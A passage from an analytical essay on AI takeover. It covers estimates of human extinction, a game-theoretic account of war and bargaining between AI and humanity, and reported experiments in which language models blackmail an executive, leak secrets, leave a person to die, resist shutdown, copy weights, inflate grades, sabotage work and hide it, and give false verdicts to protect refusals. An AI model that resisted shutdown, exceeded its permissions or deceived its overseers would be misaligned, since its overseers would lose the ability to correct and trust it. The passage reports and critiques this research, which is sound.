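and for any *w* below 1, the best choice is to give people nothing. If each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value instead, it wants to maximise

log(1 − *x*) + *w* log *x*

and the best share is *w*/(1 + *w*). An AI that cared about people a billionth as much as about everything else would then give them about a billionth of what it had, which on Greenblatt's estimate would be enough to preserve the Earth.

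Another commenter imagined an AI that counts each person's death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. It would give up at most eight million stars to save eight billion people. Our galaxy alone has about a hundred billion stars, so the AI would let everybody die if saving them meant a month's delay and the loss of even one such galaxy.

Greenblatt replied that he isn't assuming that extra resources become less valuable to the AI. He uses "slight caring" to mean being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large that is. Many people care in this way. He thinks that even fairly committed utilitarians, who try to do as much good as possible overall, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. But he accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to spare matter that people were using.

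The reply makes his position consistent, but it also makes slight caring more demanding than it sounds. The AI has to be reluctant to kill people who already exist, and it has to stay reluctant as the gain from killing them grows. Merely preferring a world with people to the same world without them isn't enough.

### Kindness that people would hate

The AI might also care about people without doing them much good. The If Anyone Builds It page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* compares this to the way people conserve nature. People who love nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, or parasites that eat their hosts alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise change people to suit its other preferences.

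Even an AI that only wanted people to get what they want could do them serious harm. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. If it kept people apart to prevent that, most of them might still ruin their own lives with careless wishes. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that all animals count almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, and expect that an AI would care about people even less than this.

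But people, unlike mosquitoes, can object. Someone trying to help who is told that the help is as bad as death will normally try something else, and an AI that could understand the objection could do the same. So several of these outcomes require an AI that wants to satisfy people but ignores what they tell it, which is possible because an AI can understand a complaint without caring about it. The examples are more convincing when people would agree to each step and still end up in a situation they would have hated.

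### How many people would die?

Greenblatt considers a scenario in which misaligned AIs have seized practically all power. He agrees with Soares that everyone would die if the AIs had no motive to keep people alive. But his speculative estimate is that there is an 85% chance they would have at least a slight motive, either because they care about people a little or because someone else, such as aliens they might meet one day, would reward them for sparing people.

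He thinks a slight motive wouldn't be enough in about 20% of cases. The AIs might be impatient, or locked in an industrial race with each other, or they might never get round to something so unimportant to them. That leaves a chance of about 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%, that a slight motive exists and saves people from industrial growth. He raises this to about 75% because the AIs might care much more, or might not want to grow so fast.

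| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if growth doesn't cause extinction | no estimate, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |

Overall, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected death toll is about half of humanity (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35). He counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their consent into something they would consider as bad as dying.

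The estimate for the takeover is especially uncertain. Greenblatt points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that mass killing early on could provoke a stronger response while an AI was still building power. Commenters answered that coup leaders usually want people to rule and countries to trade with, while an AI might want neither. John Clark Levin expects either few deaths or extinction. He argues that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them.

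But Greenblatt's estimate depends far more on his 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to spare people than on any other figure, and no experiment has measured that chance. A commenter who found his reasoning sensible still couldn't put the chance above 15%. With 15% in Greenblatt's calculation, the chance that a slight motive saves people from industrial growth falls from about 70% to 12%.

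Greenblatt later became somewhat more pessimistic. In a comment on his notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%. He gave only a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. Much of his remaining optimism depends on the AIs being rewarded for doing so by outsiders whom neither people nor AIs have ever met. He thought such rewards had a 75% chance of being enough, provided that the AIs were open to such deals and nobody offered them more to do something else.

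## Would an AI and humanity bargain or fight?

An AI that could kill everyone at almost no risk to itself would not need to bargain. But it might first spend years strong enough to threaten humanity but too weak to be sure of winning. A war at that stage could destroy the AI, and would wreck power stations, chip factories and data centres that both sides wanted. States in this position usually settle their disputes without fighting, and political scientists have tried to explain why they sometimes go to war.

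### There is usually a better deal than war

A war destroys some of what the two sides have, and they end up with some division of the rest. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that both would have done better to agree on that division beforehand. So to explain a war, we need to know why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred, not just that somebody stood to gain from fighting.

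Suppose an AI and humanity both want a stock of resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the AI has a 0.6 chance of winning everything, and each side loses 0.1 whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to people, so both prefer any split that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. The width of that range, 0.2, equals their combined losses from war, so a more destructive war would leave more room for a deal.

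This result requires that neither side likes to gamble and that they can divide what they are fighting over, but it doesn't require goodwill or shared values. Fearon thinks that most national leaders dislike gambling on war, and that states can usually make a prize divisible by adding money or other concessions. But an AI might have a goal that took at least 0.9 of the resources to achieve, and no use for less. It would then turn down 0.7 and take its 0.6 chance of winning everything. So whether an AI would accept a deal depends on what it wants as well as how strong it is.

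### Striking before the AI grows stronger

If everyone expects the AI's chance of winning to rise to 0.9 next year, people may decide to strike first. Fighting next year would be worth 0.8 to the AI, so it would reject any bargain that gave it less. People could then expect at most 0.2, whereas fighting now is worth 0.3 to them.

The AI would like to prevent this by promising to take only 0.6 next year, but people know it would gain by breaking that promise once it was stronger. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*. It gives people a reason to fight now even if they don't expect the AI to attack them later, because they would have to accept a worse peace once it was stronger.

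The AI could offer to compensate people in advance. But even if it gave them everything this year and 0.2 from then on, that would match the 0.3 from fighting only if this year made up at least an eighth of all that was at stake, so people with centuries to lose would refuse. A slower rise in the AI's chance of winning would make peace easier, because the AI would have longer to compensate them. A smaller rise would also help. If the chance rose only to 0.8, people might still get as much as 0.3 next year and would have less reason to fight.

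Surprise can cause the same trouble without any change in strength. Suppose attacking first raises either side's chance of winning by 0.15. The AI could get 0.65 by attacking first, so it won't settle for less. People could get 0.45 by attacking first, so they will leave the AI at most 0.55. No split satisfies both, although a split could leave both better off than a war would. Fearon doubts that the advantage of surprise often starts wars by itself, and notes that even in July 1914 leaders didn't reason this way. He thinks it more often narrows the range of possible deals, which makes other problems harder to solve. Powell (2006) argues that one basic mechanism produces preventive wars, first strikes and conflicts over things that would themselves change the balance of power.

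### How an AI differs from a rival state

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies this model to AIs roughly as powerful as humanity and argues that much of what keeps states at peace would be missing.

Two sides can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both if they disagree about who would win a war. If the AI thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning and people think it has a 0.5 chance, the AI will insist on at least 0.7 and people will concede at most 0.6. Goldstein expects disagreements like this because nobody knows how to turn an AI's exam scores into a chance of winning a war. No such war has ever happened, and some human weapons, such as germs, would be useless against machines. Developers also know little about how a trained system reaches its goals, and it may behave differently outside the situations they tested.

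Goldstein accepts that a war might be equally hard for both sides to predict, in which case they could still agree on the odds. But he thinks an AI and people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People who assume machines can only obey may also see no need to bargain, because they are certain they would win.

Talking may not settle a disagreement about who would win. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Fearon argues that the Japanese couldn't persuade the Russians of this without giving away information that would put their plans, and so those chances, at risk. An AI that had found a way to shut down power grids would have the same problem, because people would fix the weakness as soon as they learned of it.

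Goldstein also expects the balance of power to shift faster than it does between states. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may increasingly improve themselves. Some of the obvious compromises would also shift power, which makes them harder to accept. In 1939, Finland refused the Soviet Union's demand for a few tiny islands, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Similarly, if an AI accepted an off switch, or people let an AI improve itself, the side that made the concession would be weaker in every later negotiation.

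Unlike a government, an AI might be able to change its own goals so that it would no longer want more than 0.6 next year, and then let people check the change. This would solve the commitment problem if the check were reliable. But an AI that only pretended to change would look much the same from outside, so people would have to read its goals from its inner workings, which Goldstein says they can't yet do well.

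His remaining worry is that a war might have no limits. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So each side would hold back if it expected the other to. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that armies limit wars by stopping at obvious lines that both sides recognise, such as a coast or the first use of gas. Limits are easier to keep if both sides have something similar to lose. But an AI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

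This is a better reason to expect a war to escalate than to expect one to start. In Fearon's model, the prospect of a more destructive war should make both sides more eager to settle. Fearon also thinks states that only needed to coordinate could probably do so by talking, and an AI could talk too. Goldstein himself suggests limits that people could propose in advance, such as a published list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers, or a territory for AIs in Antarctica.

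The stronger part of his case is the speed at which AI's power could grow. That speed also means people might start the fighting by trying to shut down or retrain an AI while they still could. An AI that expected this would have a reason to attack first.

### Could property and contracts keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law encourages this kind of conflict. An AI is its owner's property, so an owner who finds that its goals only partly match the company's can delete it, retrain it or replace it with a better match. The AI can keep nothing that it earns and can't enforce any promise that people make to it. Salib and Goldstein represent the resulting choices with these payoffs:

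| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and people each get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

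A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose people made the AI work for them but treated it well enough to leave it with a payoff of 1,500, and kept 3,500 for themselves. The AI would accept this, since fighting back would bring it only 1,000. But the arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer this to leaving it alone. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because every improvement in the AI's treatment would come at their expense.

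Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, because the courts might not survive the war to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each exchange like this is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

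Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In one experiment, giving Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares made them more likely to vote for peace. But both cases involved only humans, and neither side could expect the other to be obsolete in ten years.

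The model also makes trade look safer than it is. Salib and Goldstein say that if the two sides cared less about later gains, they would just need more exchanges. But more exchanges are enough only if both sides care nearly as much about later gains as about present ones. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, an AI could value gains about 20% less for each year of delay and still prefer trade. With one exchange a month, that yearly drop would have to be less than 1%.

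The rights also don't rule out mutual attack. An AI that expects people to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If a long future of trade is worth 6,000, the AI should trade only if it sees at least a 50% chance that people will too. If it is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. So the rights would turn a situation in which attacking is always the better choice into one in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, which is still a considerable improvement.

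The most important assumption is that an attacker gets 5,000 once and nothing afterwards. An AI that had defeated humanity would presumably use what it had seized. If that brought in more than 3 in the time an exchange takes, trade would never catch up. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails once people have nothing left to offer. They think this could take a long time, even after AIs are better at every job, as long as the AI's scarcest resource is something that people don't need.

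Their example is an AI that wants to find prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers instead of using chips to control repair robots, because people can live without chips. If it is short of energy, it would do the work itself and also take people's energy. So the case for peaceful trade may depend on which resource runs out first.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every right that people have. They expect rights to self-improvement, unlimited copying and privacy to make people less safe. The first two would let AIs gain power quickly, and privacy would make their strength harder to judge. Goldstein thinks both problems lead to war.

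### Would a stronger AI tax people instead of robbing them?

Salib and Goldstein need courts that an AI can't simply ignore. Thompson asks what the AI that wants people's zinc would do without them. It can trade for the zinc or steal it. Thompson then takes away people's protections step by step:

| Situation | What people can do | When the AI doesn't take everything |
|---|---|---|
| The government can punish the AI | Punish theft | Punishing a theft costs people less than putting up with it |
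| The AI is too strong to punish but has rivals | Move some production to a rival's territory | The AI is patient, and the rivals don't collude |
| One AI dominates | Nothing | The AI is patient |
| A strong AI has only one chance to take the zinc | Produce only what they need for themselves | The AI is patient enough to pay in advance; otherwise it ignores them |

Even in the best of these situations, people won't punish a theft if doing so would hurt them more than losing the zinc. An AI could exploit this by taking a little at a time.

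To see why patience matters, suppose one AI dominates. If it seizes all the zinc, it gets 100 tonnes this year but only 10 tonnes in each later year, because people then see little point in mining. If it takes a limited tax, it gets 40 tonnes every year. An AI that values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's will choose the tax. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. On this view, the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave.

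But the model assumes that the AI can't replace the miners. Suppose its robots could get 50 tonnes a year out of the same mines. Seizing the mines would then bring in 100 tonnes this year and 50 in each later year. That is more than the tax would bring in every year, so even a patient AI would gain more by seizing them. Thompson relies on comparative advantage to keep human labour valuable to the AI. That argument, like Salib and Goldstein's, depends on whether keeping people at work uses up something that the AI wants more.

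The model's result for the last situation in the table is also too hopeful. Thompson says that people do worse with each step, yet the model gives them their best possible result there if the AI pays in advance. People can hold out for payment only if the AI can't force them to work. Thompson considers slavery and argues that a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education where these raised output. That may well be true, but it means that people could be enslaved and still count as "avoiding catastrophe" in this model.

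### Getting rich within the law

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI, thinks that an AI whose goals differed from ours would more likely make a deal with people than fight them, because it could get rich lawfully, by working and trading, more easily than by conquest. He sees no good reason to expect the usual causes of war to apply between people and AIs. Still, he puts the chance that a misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5% if AI transforms the world this century.

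Barnett's argument is persuasive for an AI that depends on a working economy and could lose a war. Such an AI would risk everything it owned by attacking, and it could buy most of what it wanted. But wealth can also bring power. An AI that owned most data centres and power stations would find conquest far easier than it did when it owned nothing, and it might also be able to change the laws that had restrained it. Getting rich lawfully could therefore cause the kind of shift in power that leads people to consider striking first. The argument would be stronger if something stopped the AI from using its wealth to gain control.

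Peace could also leave people much worse off than they are now. In a negotiation, nobody has a selfish reason to accept less than they could get without a deal. The most that people can demand is what they could expect to win in a war, plus what the war would cost the AI, and both amounts shrink as the AI gets stronger:

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI | Most that people could get |
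|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The costs here are only illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. In the last row, Fearon's model still predicts a deal, but the deal gives people at most one ten-thousandth of what is at stake.

That might be plenty if the AI had already spread to other stars, but far too little if the two sides were dividing only what exists today. Housing everyone as densely as in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take more than 4% of the world's land, and farming now uses about a third. An early deal could therefore be better than extinction but still leave room for only a small part of humanity. Survival is also hard to divide. If keeping everyone alive took 5% of the resources and the AI would concede at most 2%, no deal could save everyone, and the people left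 out would have nothing to lose by fighting.

War may be most likely while the outcome is still in doubt, because that is when hidden capabilities and fast growth are most dangerous. Once an AI is certain to win and everyone knows it, the two sides have little left to disagree about, and the AI's chance of winning can't rise any further. Goldstein says his analysis stops applying to an AI vastly stronger than people, and he compares conflict with such an AI to a human stepping on an anthill.

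People could try to ensure that an AI would lose a lot by going to war. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI valued if it took over. If such a system could reliably destroy 5% of what was at stake, people could demand up to 5% even if they were sure to lose a war. But the system would have to keep working while a much more capable opponent tried to disable it, and a false alarm could destroy things that people needed too.

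## What have AI models done when their goals or survival were threatened?

In Salib and Goldstein's game, an AI attacks people because it expects them to delete or retrain it. Since 2025, researchers have put language models in simulations of that situation and recorded what they did, but it is harder to establish what the models wanted. A model might write a threatening email to protect a goal, because it misread an instruction, or because it recognised a story in which such an email usually comes next.

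### Blackmail in a fictional company

In the best-known of these experiments, Anthropic tested 16 models in 2025, including some of its own. Each model played Alex, an AI that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without anyone's approval. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to replace Alex later that day. Nobody told Alex to use the affair against Kyle.

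The researchers varied whether the company was about to replace Alex or had made clear that it wouldn't. They also varied whether Alex had an assigned goal, usually to serve American interests, that the company was abandoning, or had no assigned goal and no conflict with the company. A second scenario tested for espionage instead of blackmail by having an apparent competitor ask Alex for a military contractor's secret blueprints. In a third, Kyle was trapped in a server room where the air and heat would kill him. Alex could cancel the automatic call for help, although its instructions allowed this only for false alarms.

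Anthropic uses the term *agentic misalignment* for cases in which a model working as an agent chooses by itself to do harm, against its operator's wishes, to serve a goal. The table shows how often six of the models did this, out of 100 runs in each condition:

| Model | Blackmail, both pressures | Blackmail, replacement only | Espionage, goal conflict only | Leaving Kyle to die, both pressures |
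|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

Under both pressures, 15 of the 16 models blackmailed Kyle at least occasionally, although Qwen3-235B did so in only 9% of runs. Every model leaked the blueprints at least sometimes. For the lethal scenario, the researchers left out models that cancelled alerts in more than 1% of runs without a motive, because those models had probably misunderstood the situation. Seven of the remaining ten models left Kyle to die more than half the time.

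When the researchers removed both pressures, this behaviour almost disappeared. No model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked the blueprints once in 100 runs. So finding Kyle's secret wasn't enough to make the models use it.

### What were the models after?

GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs when it had an assigned goal to protect, but almost never when the only threat was replacement. It also leaked the blueprints in nearly every run, even though the emails guaranteed that it would stay in use. It seems to have been protecting its assigned goal rather than itself. That explanation fits Claude Opus 4 less well, because it blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs without any assigned goal, even though the emails said its replacement had exactly the same priorities.

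In their written reasoning from those runs, some models argued that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be a mistake. Others doubted that the new system would share their priorities, or distrusted Kyle because of the affair. Some just asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects that a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up all played a part, but can't say how much each contributed.

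The models also used different methods to pursue the same goal. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 posed as an automated security alert and wrote to Kyle's wife instead of threatening him. Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole company about the affair to damage Kyle's credibility enough to stop him. This is some evidence of desire in the functional sense, but it covers only one afternoon in one story, and a desire that lasted no longer than that would be very limited.

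The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, in four pairs of opposites, and reversed the company's aims whenever they reversed the goal. The model leaked the blueprints at least occasionally under all eight goals, roughly as instrumental convergence predicts. The rates ranged from 84% when its goal was individual autonomy to 2% when its goal was to let ethical principles guide every decision. An agent can evidently have a use for a harmful act and still rarely commit it if it also wants to behave ethically.

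The researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to endanger people, use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information. When both its goals and its survival were threatened, these instructions reduced blackmail from 96% to 37% and leaks from 96% to 75%. Several models wrote that an action was unethical and then took it anyway.

### No honest way out

These figures come from scenarios the researchers deliberately made desperate. The emails implied that employees had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody senior to him was reachable in time, and that his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also revised the scenarios repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Anthropic says that models preferred ethical ways of achieving their goals when these were available, and that it knew of no such misbehaviour in real use at the time.

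The rates therefore measure how models act when they have few other options, but not how often they end up in that situation. The researchers reply that they were looking for early warnings, and that similar situations will become more common as companies give agents more work and more access. They also point out that most of the other models blackmailed Kyle at high rates too, even though the scenarios had been tuned only against Claude models.

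Another worry is that the models were playing a part. A model that finds a secret affair and a five o'clock deadline in the same inbox might blackmail Kyle because the story seems to be heading that way. Anthropic calls this a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage should eventually go off.

To test whether Claude Opus 4 was knowingly acting out a fiction, the researchers asked it to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real company. In 500 runs, it called the situation real 107 times and a test 324 times, and didn't commit to either in the other 69. It blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs it called real but only 6.5% of those it called a test. If it had been knowingly acting out a fiction, we would expect more blackmail in the runs it called a test.

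This reply is useful, but it doesn't settle the matter. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what is driving it. Being absorbed in the role of a cornered AI may also make a model more likely both to declare the scene real and to send the threat. Anthropic later explained that the models had fallen back on what they had read about how AIs behave, which supports part of the objection.

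Even a model that is only role-playing can do harm, since it can send its threat to a real executive. But role-play would affect what we should expect the model to do next. A model that is following a plot should behave differently once the situation stops resembling a story, whereas a model that wants to survive should keep trying to survive.

### Shutting down in the middle of a maths test

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Each model used a command to fetch the problems one at a time. Partway through, the model saw a notice that using the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of runs.

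The models may have resisted shutdown because they couldn't do maths while off, much as Omohundro's chess-playing robot would resist because it couldn't play chess while off. Or their instructions may simply have conflicted, since the researchers had told them to complete the problems. Nothing suggested that shutdown would do more than interrupt that work. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

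Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then made the request clearer by telling three leading models exactly how to let themselves be shut down, which was to keep fetching problems. The models stopped resisting. They also stopped resisting when told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, and that they would be wiped. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted harder after learning that. More likely, these models had kept going earlier because they thought finishing the problems was their job.

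Thorstad adds that the test involved only one task and no serious harm, and that one model caused most of the trouble. The last point holds only when the models were instructed to allow shutdown, because all three resisted without that instruction. But he is right that the results provide little evidence about whether an AI would resist shutdown to keep causing a catastrophe. They do show that a model can evade shutdown without a desire to survive, if its operator doesn't tell it that shutdown takes priority.

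### Who supplies the goal?

If instructions can make a model resist shutdown, they may also explain much of the other behavior reported here. Elstner describes a study of agents in four realistic settings where scheming could help them preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. Scheming meant covertly pursuing a goal against their operators' wishes. The models almost never schemed. The only exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which did so in 3% of runs in one setting.

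The researchers could raise these rates a great deal by adding phrases they had written to encourage the agent to act independently and pursue its goal. Phrases taken from the instructions of real products rarely had this effect. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* also found that goals stated in the instructions strongly influenced how much GPT-5 deceived people. In some of those tests, GPT-5 deliberately did badly so that nobody would remove its abilities, which it needed for a long-term goal.

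According to *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, phrases that encourage long-term thinking and independence can make Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview more or less deceptive, depending on the rest of its instructions.

All this suggests that the models mostly took their final goals from whoever wrote the prompt. That is reassuring about spontaneous ambition, but less so about agents in general, since people use agents by giving them goals. In Anthropic's study, the model's assigned goal was to serve American interests. The model produced the idea of blackmailing Kyle as a possible way to do so, an instrumental goal that nobody had assigned.

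### Protecting another model

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether models would try to protect another AI without being asked to. They gave eight models jobs at a fictional AI company. Each model had to grade another AI's performance or manage the files that held that AI's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the model did its job properly, the company would shut the other AI down. The model could read about its past dealings with the other AI.

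All eight models schemed to protect another AI model from shutdown at least some of the time. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or graded it honestly only when they thought people were watching. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it trusted in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead. It refused tasks that would lead to the shutdown, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

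Having a colleague also made models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when alone and 31% when another model was present. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that shutting it down would leave its colleague without a partner. If that reasoning drove its behavior, it wanted to survive for the other model's sake rather than its own.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of the task. The objection that the prompt supplied the goal is therefore much weaker here, though the models may still have been role-playing. Song does not know why they behaved this way, but her team suggests it could be role-play, patterns in the training text, an overly broad idea of what counts as harm, or a genuine motive to preserve others.

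*Peer Preservation in LLMs* replicated the main tests on five of the models and generally found the same pattern, with more protection for AIs that had been good colleagues. The rates were less stable. Those for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original figures by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter's team also got different results when they reran that model. A figure like 99.7% may therefore apply only to the version of the model running when it was measured.

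The replication then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired after a bad grade. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. Models that were loyal to other AIs should have protected the human less, so this is good evidence against such loyalty. The result fits better with a general reluctance to harm whoever a decision affects, even when the operator is entitled to make that decision.

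When Kimi K2.5 copied weights or otherwise protected another model, its written reasoning included both the conflict with its instructions and a justification in 99% of cases, which suggests that the models were not simply confused about what the operator wanted. More capable models were not consistently more protective. Within the Qwen3.5 family, small models were generally more protective than large ones. More time to reason made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less so.

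The replication also tested one small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its later training. Its combined rate of these behaviours changed little, from 16.3 to 17.5 to 15.1 percentage points. By the end, it copied weights less often but was more likely to behave well only when observed, so a developer who tracked only the copying would have concluded that training had largely solved the problem.

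### A second search, in summer 2026

In 2026, Lynch and colleagues returned to agentic misalignment. Anthropic had by then made substantial progress against blackmail in the original tests, so the researchers looked for new failures in 14 more recent models. An AI auditor invented details and played the other characters in simulated workplaces, and the researchers read the results and refined the most revealing scenarios.

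In one scenario, the model worked as a research assistant at an AI company, which went ahead with an experiment that the model had objected to on AI welfare grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was much more common. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team.

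Both kinds of interference suggest that the model cared how the experiment turned out, but they pose very different risks. If a team knows about an objection, it can overrule it or reconsider, but otherwise it may release a model that lacks a property the team believes it has. In the clearest case, Gemini admitted the sabotage only after the project leader's questions made it impossible to mislead her by omission.

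In another scenario, about obedience, a company founder asked the model to help close his business, and the files showed that he had paid himself money and was hiding it from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records to help him in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. GPT-5.5 sometimes helped, sometimes refused and sometimes warned the investors without telling the founder. Altering the records is harmful, but it is weak evidence of what a model wants, because the founder had asked for it.

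When the models believed that an AI company was publishing a misleading safety result, they leaked confidential information themselves in only 9 of 260 runs across 13 models. That count excludes indirect attempts, in which a model gives a worried employee evidence and encouragement until she speaks out, because Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to score them automatically.

The most direct attempt at survival came in a simulation based on the matplotlib incident. The agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had been instructed to comply gracefully with a shutdown. When the operator began one, it copied its memory to a public site, and after the operator objected, it secretly kept another copy. It had no unfinished task that required this, so the case is more suggestive of a desire to survive than the maths test. However, it is a single run in a scenario modelled on a famous story about a rogue agent.

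Lynch and colleagues warn that their search was designed to find failures and that they refined each scenario against particular models. Suppose a model would sabotage its operator in one situation out of a million. A search that found that situation and ran it 20 times could report a rate of 100%, far above the rate in ordinary use. But if agents dealt with ten million similarly varied situations a day, about ten would still end in sabotage. A test that finds no misbehavior isn't conclusive either, because a model that misbehaves 10% of the time in a scenario has a 12% chance of getting through 20 runs without doing so.

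### When the answer depends on its consequences

The part of the 2026 study that is most informative about AI desires is a test in which one model judged another. AI companies often use models this way, and the judge's verdicts can become training data. Lynch and colleagues took 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's request on ethical grounds. Some requests were for help with experiments meant to distress AI models, and others were for help with surveillance of citizens. The judge had to say whether Sonnet had followed the operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

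The researchers changed only what the judge heard about the use of its verdict. In one version, a correct verdict would help to train future models out of refusing. In another, it was the wrong verdict that would do this. In a third, they left the consequence out:

| Judge | Wrong when the truth would discourage refusals | Wrong when a false verdict would discourage them | Wrong when no consequence was stated |
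|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86% | 17% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 3% | not given here |

The records were identical throughout, so confusion about them can't explain the difference. The judges were trying to make sure that future models would keep refusing such requests. That is good evidence of a desire in the functional sense, although an AI defending its values from its makers is also a familiar story. Judges from other companies changed their answers far less. When the truth would discourage refusals, GPT-5.5 was wrong 11% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1%. But the researchers had chosen refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to care about, and had not looked as hard for subjects that might sway the other models.

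This experiment also helps show how much of the dishonesty came from forcing the judges to choose. When they could officially decline to answer, the Claude models mostly did, and most of the dishonesty went away. Several still gave false verdicts, from 4% of the time for Mythos Preview to 27% for Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic wants its models to refuse some requests on ethical grounds, and a person might sympathise with a judge that didn't want to train such refusals out of them. But Anthropic does not want a model to protect even a good value by giving its developers false information, because they would then be unable to correct a bad one.

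### A model that thinks about its own training

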